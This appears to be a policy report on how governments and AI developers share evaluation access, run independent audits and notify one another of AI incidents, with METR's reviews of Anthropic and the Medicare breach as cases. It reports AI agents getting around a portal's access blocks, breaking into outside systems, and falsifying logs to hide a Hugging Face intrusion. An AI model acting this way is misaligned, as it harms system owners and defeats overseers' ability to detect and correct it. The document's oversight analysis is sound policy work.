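In most countries, a safety institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. The developer also decides which version the testers get, how long they have, and whether they can see how the model has behaved inside the company. Test results can support a policy only if the developer and the institute have agreed on what each must provide to the other.

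Such a settlement is often called alignment between the public and private sectors. This is unrelated to the alignment of AI models, which means getting them to do what people intend. The two sectors are aligned when their duties, information and incentives are compatible. A developer can then meet all its duties at once, each side learns what it needs in time to act, and a developer that finds a danger is better off reporting it than keeping quiet.

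Companies and officials can cooperate without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. An airline may think an inspection is pointless and still hand over its maintenance records. Close agreement can be a bad sign, because it is typical of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Outsiders may not be able to tell honest agreement from capture until a test goes badly for a company and the regulator has to decide what to do.

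How well a fine deters a developer from releasing an unsafe model depends on how much regulators can find out. Suppose a month's delay would cost the developer $200 million, and the fine is $1 billion. If regulators have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the fault, the expected fine is $100 million, and the developer gains by releasing the model. Above 20 per cent, it gains by waiting. If the government can't see inside the company and the chance stays at 10 per cent, the fine would have to be more than $2 billion to make waiting worthwhile.

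### What each side holds

Developers have the models, including unreleased ones, and the logs of what those models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which gives an idea of how large these logs can be.

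That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses risks from advanced AI. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. No government could have run that scan from outside. But Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to METR, so giving an outside group access was useful even before METR had read the records.

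When a company doesn't volunteer such information, even the affected government may not have it. Information Age reported that Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

Governments can also compel disclosure, prosecute, and keep a product off the market, which companies cannot do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as resources that no private company can replicate. These resources matter for test design. A developer might build a test around a weapon-making step that looks hard in textbooks but proved easy in real weapons programmes, and only people with access to secret files would know this.

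Companies and governments have good reason to share information about software flaws, because both want to fix them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse for this information with companies that volunteer, according to CGTN (2026). Secret evidence about a model's dangers is harder to share. If officials restrict a model because of intelligence that its developer can't see, the developer can't point out mistakes in that intelligence. Giving a few of the developer's staff security clearance to see the evidence would help.

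### Conditions for relying on a company's evidence

Testers need enough access to check a company's claims. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches nearly every forbidden action by its AI agents. A tester who has only the developer's report can judge whether the argument makes sense, but one with access to the monitoring system can stage 60 forbidden actions and count how many it catches. If the system missed one in twenty, it would catch all 60 only about 5 per cent of the time, so catching all 60 would be good evidence of a lower miss rate, at least for actions like the staged ones.

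The testers also have to finish before the model can do harm. For an open-weight model, that means before publication. For a closed one, even the release date may be too late, because developers use new models internally first. A government that begins its tests shortly before release would miss this period of internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

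Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator. An evaluator who depends on the developer may go easy on it, and letting the developer choose can distort even honest results. Suppose three competent evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, independently of one another. If the developer hires all three and can keep their reports private, there is a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one report will be clean, and the developer can publish only that one. If a government picks one evaluator and publishes whatever they find, the chance of a clean report is 30 per cent.

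Companies, in turn, need to know that outsiders will protect their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A government laboratory would need to be at least as strict, since weights stolen from it would be as dangerous as weights stolen from the developer.

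The public still needs to know what evaluators concluded and whether the published evidence is enough to support it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models. Officials have good reasons to keep the contents of a weapons test secret, but far fewer for withholding the rules of the review.

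A bad result must also have a consequence, preferably one both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a delay, extra safeguards or the loss of a government contract. Otherwise a developer can allow full access, read a damning report and release the model anyway.

The order in which governments meet these conditions matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, an auditor can't judge whether a company's controls are good enough until someone has defined "good enough".

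### Four agreements, from Seoul to Paris

The table compares four agreements on these points.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code and the AI Act | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris text, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company decides | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model | An auditor checks internal controls | Developers disclose known risks |
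| Time before release | No fixed period | Risk report due by release | No fixed period | No timetable announced |
| Choice of evaluator | The company | The company, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | The company | "Independent", with no selector named |
| Secrets | Companies can withhold sensitive details from the public | Officials have a legal duty of confidentiality | Left to the company and its auditor | Only non-sensitive results become public |
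| Publication | Safety frameworks | Summaries, where needed | Reports go to a board committee | A public directory of results |
| Consequence | None from outside | Fines, or removal from the market | The company fixes the problem | No sanctions announced |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to set its own limits for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk within those limits. Each also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in its assessments.

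In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

There is better evidence about similar promises that companies made to the US government a year earlier. Eight of those companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights well without disclosing how, but a government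 can't rely on a promise if it can't tell whether the company kept it.

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties on general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order the developer to withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

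For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion. If a month's delay costs the company $200 million, even that fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay is more than one in six. The Commission's power to inspect therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

The code is weaker on timing and on who picks the evaluators. Developers have to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, so officials may first read about a danger on launch day. Developers also choose their own outside evaluators, and can go without if they search and find nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Commission can correct a mistake after release by having the developer withdraw the model, but this doesn't work for open-weight models.

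On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

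Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after quite different checks. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may well start before they have a standard to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same kind of sequencing problem in OpenAI's blueprint.

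The accord still improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect. It requires all six companies to let an auditor in, whereas the Seoul terms let a company exclude outsiders entirely as long as it said so. A board committee that has read a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text at an online meeting organised by President Emmanuel Macron of France (Libnanews, 2026). They committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory. If companies add their results, governments without their own testers could look up how a model performed. But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,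 stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best available example of what outsiders can learn about a frontier developer. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

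Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The company also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

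In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that case. METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

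Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

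If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, each stronger model needs a new safety argument, and Anthropic's methods may not be good enough to produce one. Jurkovic and colleagues also couldn't check the company's account against its logs. A government that read their review could reasonably have left Anthropic's July models in use, but it would have had no grounds for trusting the next ones.

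The terms changed while that review was under way. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had promised evaluators access like that of employees, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

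A separate METR project, started before that announcement, showed what deeper access can reveal. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that the models' abilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

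However, readers could check less of this review than of the October one. Anthropic couldn't hide that it had redacted material, because METR had the right to disclose that and to say whether its findings depended on what was removed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR as confirming that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

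Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since faster development elsewhere would make the danger worse. But outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for commercial reasons. A government official with the right clearance could read all the redacted material and judge this without publishing any of it.

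METR is also less independent than a public inspector. Donations fund it and it takes no payment from developers, but they give it access and free use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has published unwelcome findings, which suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. The point about revocable authority is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's character.

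The small number of researchers is a further limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice.

No outside consequence followed when METR found that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed its thresholds, and McCandlish promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks. METR's criticism has some effect. After reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. But revising a report changes the company's account of the risk and may not reduce the risk itself.

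### Capture, competition law and voluntary promises

In November 2026, Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

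Established companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. A capability threshold removes most of this problem because companies without a frontier model wouldn't have to comply, though a newcomer that reached the frontier would still bear the cost. The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals, since it would slow whichever company was ahead.

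Companies can also capture policy by helping to write a law that is too weak. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. On his reading, the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei replied by listing steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as backing California's AI law SB 53, limiting access to its Mythos model for months and calling for a government power to block releases.

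Those sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still propose a bad law. A better test of a proposal is who would choose the evaluators, set the thresholds and act on a bad result. By that test, the White House accord is more open to capture than Amodei's November plan, because its six signatories choose their own auditors and are to meet regularly to set standards for their own industry.

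Developers who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which usually forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less because customers then pay more or get less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

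The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right for most of the cooperation this section has described. Companies can share a method for testing dangerous abilities without agreeing on prices, products or release dates, and regulators could tell them which exchanges are legally safe. A joint delay is different because the delay itself restricts what customers can buy. If a government orders every developer to wait, the companies don't need to agree among themselves, and officials who answer to voters make the decision.

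The hardest of these objections to answer is that voluntary promises are weak. A company can break a promise, reinterpret it or withdraw it when a competitor gets ahead, and the companies that most need watching may never sign. The best defence is that voluntary schemes let both sides find out what works before a legislature fixes it in law. METR began by reading a report, and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing a review. Within a few weeks METR had staff inside the company, a faster change than any law on access could have made.

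Governments can also penalize broken promises without creating a new regulator, for instance by buying AI only from developers that pass an independent audit. OpenAI's blueprint includes such a requirement, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls a procurement gate. It would give companies that want government contracts a reason to keep their word, but it would have little influence on a foreign developer or one that publishes its weights and sells nothing to the government.

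## Telling other governments about serious AI incidents

Incident notification means promptly reporting a serious AI incident to the affected government or to another government. Its purpose is to let the recipient limit the damage, so a late report loses most of its value. If a foreign developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, for example, a government may need a warning from the developer within hours, even if it has no power over that developer.

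Companies and governments also report incidents for other reasons. Public disclosure informs everyone, including attackers, so it may have to wait until someone has fixed the flaw. Researchers publish papers to explain why a model misbehaved, but this can take months, and the papers needn't name the victim. A report to a company's home regulator helps it supervise the company, but the information reaches the affected country only if the regulator passes it on.

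A company can be fairly open about its failures while an affected government remains uninformed. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, none of them covered a break-in at an Australian government website that the company had known about since August. OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on what it calls a "Slow Track".

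### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. It ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the blocks.

The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The rest come from Tom's Hardware and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

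| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest (11 August in the United States) | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and alerts the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
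| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The agent read non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal didn't hold individual claims, bank details or medical histories, the Cyprus Mail reported.

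Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other government websites looked "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

OpenAI found the break-in only because it was reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then took about four weeks to write to Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, even though it had better contacts in Canberra. Marles had met its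 chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The Australian side also did badly. Its own systems never detected the intrusion. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and were used to receiving hoaxes there, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Even after reading it, officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them.

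The government closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the review itself. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but accepting it does not yet oblige any company to report. Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, and police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

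### Where the 84 days went

Albanese's figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the break-in, and 29 afterwards.

EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours after becoming aware of a data breach to report it to the authorities. If the law had set OpenAI the same deadline for notifying Australia, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Australia would still have waited 57 days, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI became aware of the incident. A deadline that starts at awareness also gives companies a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

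A law that requires developers to report incidents therefore also needs to require them to look for incidents. If OpenAI had been required to search the records of each run within seven days and then report within 72 hours, Australia could have known in about ten days. The law could demand no more than a competent search, since no monitoring system catches everything. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Developers would therefore have to keep records that their agents can't alter.

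The six companies in the White House accord have since voluntarily agreed to announce, by the end of 2026, a process for monitoring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. None of the commitments CNA lists would by itself result in a warning to the Australian government.

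A legal deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet it. Services Australia had to assess possible breaches of personal data within 30 days, but auditors found that between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches in the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

### What states must report about nuclear accidents and disease

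Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires states to notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Health Regulations, which states rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, impose a similar duty for disease, requiring states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

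| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An accident at a reactor or in another listed activity that releases radioactive material or probably will | An event that may amount to an international health emergency |
| Threshold | The release may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Yes" to at least two of four questions; a few diseases, such as smallpox, always count |
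| Clock | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess urgent reports, then 24 hours to notify |
| Contact | A contact point in each state and at the IAEA, available continuously | A national office that the WHO can reach at all times |
| Confidentiality | States can supply information in confidence | The WHO generally holds back a notice from other states until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread |
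| Follow-up | Updates, and prompt answers to affected states | Further reports, and a first reply to WHO queries within 24 hours |

The four health questions are whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Officials can answer them before they know the cause, so questions like these suit AI incidents. The regulations also oblige states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, so the duty to report doesn't depend entirely on what a government happens to notice.

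Neither agreement has penalties for a state that fails to report an incident, but radiation and infection are hard to hide from neighbours. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day, which it could do because the regulations let it act on unofficial information. AI has no equivalent body, and the Medicare case shows that a victim can fail to notice an intrusion for months. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on developers' own records.

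It would also have to specify which state has the duty to notify others. The health regulations mainly cover events in a state's own territory, but OpenAI's agent did its damage in Australia while the company and its logs were in the United States. The nuclear convention is a better model, since it covers accidents involving companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. With an open-weight model, the original developer may know nothing about an incident, so whichever government discovers it would have to notify the others.

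### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two main host states, have agreed to set up their own incident channel. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to high-level talks near San Francisco in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went poorly. Attendees said the Chinese officials treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Interest revived in May 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

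After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in terminology, with the White House calling AI "super intelligence". President Trump made clear that there were limits, telling reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

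US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff a warning channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) pointed out.

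The experts whom VOA interviewed gave different answers about which incidents would prompt a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notices when an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A repeat of the Medicare breach on a Chinese website would meet Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

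Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

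Reports of the Shenzhen meeting mention no decision on what would trigger use of the channel or who would staff it. For now, the channel has a purpose and the support of both governments, but none of the operating details that the nuclear and health agreements specify. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The parts of a working system

The definition of a serious incident has to cover accidents that companies don't regard as security incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security matter but treated its models' misbehavior on a wiki as misalignment. A government whose system has been entered needs to know, however the company classifies the incident. The definition should also include near misses, because the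 same fault may do real damage next time.

A threshold based only on harm would exclude too much. The Medicare breach did little damage, yet it showed that an agent would break into a government system to finish a routine task. A version of the four health questions might work better:

- Did an AI system act without authorisation?
- Has the incident affected another country, or could it soon?
- Could that country mistake it for a deliberate attack?
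- Could it cause serious harm if it happened again elsewhere?

An incident would require a notice if it got two "yes" answers. The Medicare breach gets at least two. A global ChatGPT outage in July 2026 gets only one, because it affected users in several countries but involved no unauthorised action. The outage caused no harm under the OECD's definition (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026).

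The reporting deadline should allow for a short first report and a detailed one later. OpenAI's wish to check its facts was reasonable, but it could have sent Services Australia three sentences in August and the details later. Speed matters because attackers can exploit flaws quickly. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, HeadTopics reported. By that measure, even 72 hours is a long time to wait when a flaw is still open.

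Each government needs a named office that can receive a notice at any hour and knows which officials to alert. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because Norway's advance notice of the launch hadn't reached them. Regular drills would expose that kind of gap, and a shared directory would help a company find the right contacts when its AI agent has touched systems in thirty countries. Australia also has an interest in a common reporting format. The *Terms of Reference* that its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) issued for the rapid review mention work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

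Confidentiality has to protect both the victim and the sender. The affected government needs the details of the flaw, but other governments may need only a warning to check similar systems, at least until there is a fix. Australia's review also suggested protecting companies that report promptly, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use information about cyber incidents. That protection should cover only the report, so that developers remain liable for carelessness.

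Follow-up starts with the recipient acknowledging the message. With an acknowledgement, OpenAI would have known within hours whether anyone had read its message. The sender should then confirm that it has stopped the agent, preserve the logs, and answer questions. Both sides should agree when the incident is over.

### False alarms and the fear of looking weak

A low threshold for reporting produces false alarms. Suppose monitoring in one country detects 1,000 unusual events a year, ten of them serious enough that another government needs to know. If officials report 90 per cent of the serious events and 5 per cent of the others, they will send about 59 notices, only nine of them about serious events. With a stricter threshold, they might report only 1 per cent of the others but also only 60 per cent of the serious events, leaving four serious events unreported.

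Fifty-nine notices a year is little more than one a week. A small technical staff could check that many, and catching three more serious incidents would justify the work. But fifty-nine would be far too many for a hotline between presidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Specialists can handle most others, provided that each notice includes its urgency and the sender's level of confidence.

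The fear of revealing weakness is harder to deal with. A government that reports an incident reveals to rivals that a developer lost control of its model, and perhaps what the model can do. Other countries may also punish it for reporting. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned travel from southern Africa within days, and South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for being good at detecting variants. A state that expects this treatment will be slower to report. Governments could promise not to impose sanctions or trade restrictions solely because of a prompt notice, though that promise would be difficult to keep if the public were frightened.

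If a government doesn't tell a military rival about an AI incident, the rival might mistake it for an attack. Beijing might do so if an American agent entered a Chinese power company's network, for example. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't an attack. A notice alone might not be enough, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could also call it an accident. The notice would be more believable if it arrived before the victim detected the intrusion and included the agent's original instructions and a record of what it did. However, the developer and its government would be least willing to share those instructions and records.

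## Coordinating national rules without making them identical

Governments receive incident notices only after a model is in use, so preventing incidents requires rules for developers. For inherently international risks, those rules have to hold in more than one country, but they don't have to be identical. Two countries can accept the same safety test even if they disagree about copyright and liability.

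Governments can fit their rules together in at least six ways, which differ mainly in how much freedom each state gives up.

| Form | What a state gives up | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Almost nothing | A common vocabulary and a public record of aims | Each government interprets them as it likes |
| Common technical standards | Its own choice of test methods and formats | Results that other states can compare | The standard goes out of date, or states set different pass marks |
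| Mutual recognition | Its own full test before release | Less repeated testing | Every state inherits the first tester's error |
| Harmonised law | The freedom to write its own duties | The same duties for developers in every member state | Members take years to agree on it or correct it, and enforce it unevenly |
| Certification of jurisdictions, backed by trade limits | Trade with countries that fail | A price for lax oversight | Members can't afford to shut out their main suppliers |
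| International institution | Some authority over standards or inspections | Permanent staff and a regular place to settle disputes | It moves too slowly, or the host states stay out |

Shared principles are general aims like those in the Bletchley Declaration, and a government can endorse them without changing what it does. Common technical standards specify how to run a test or write an incident report. They make results comparable but don't determine how governments respond. Two countries' institutes could run the same hacking test and both find that a model succeeds 15 per cent of the time. If one government allows release below 20 per cent and the other only below 10 per cent, the two governments will reach opposite decisions.

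Harmonised law imposes the same duties in every member state, as the EU's AI Act does in 27 countries. The same law can still have unequal effects if one country has fifty inspectors and another has two. For general-purpose models, the EU avoided this by giving enforcement to the European Commission instead of national authorities.

States can also begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties, and add detailed protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes this approach for AI.

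Certifying jurisdictions means judging a country's oversight as a whole instead of each product. The EU already bans airlines from some countries whose authorities supervise them poorly, which gives those airlines a reason to press their governments to improve. Under a similar system for AI, governments would refuse models from countries with inadequate oversight. That might work against a small country that uses lax rules to attract developers. It would be much harder to use against the United States, because many foreign companies and hospitals rely on American models.

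### One test for five states

Suppose five states each want to test a new model, and a full test takes six weeks. If they test one after another, perhaps because the developer has only one team to help them, testing takes 30 weeks. Under mutual recognition, one state runs the six-week test, and the other four in turn each spend a week checking its methods and logs. Testing then takes 10 weeks (6 + 4 × 1).

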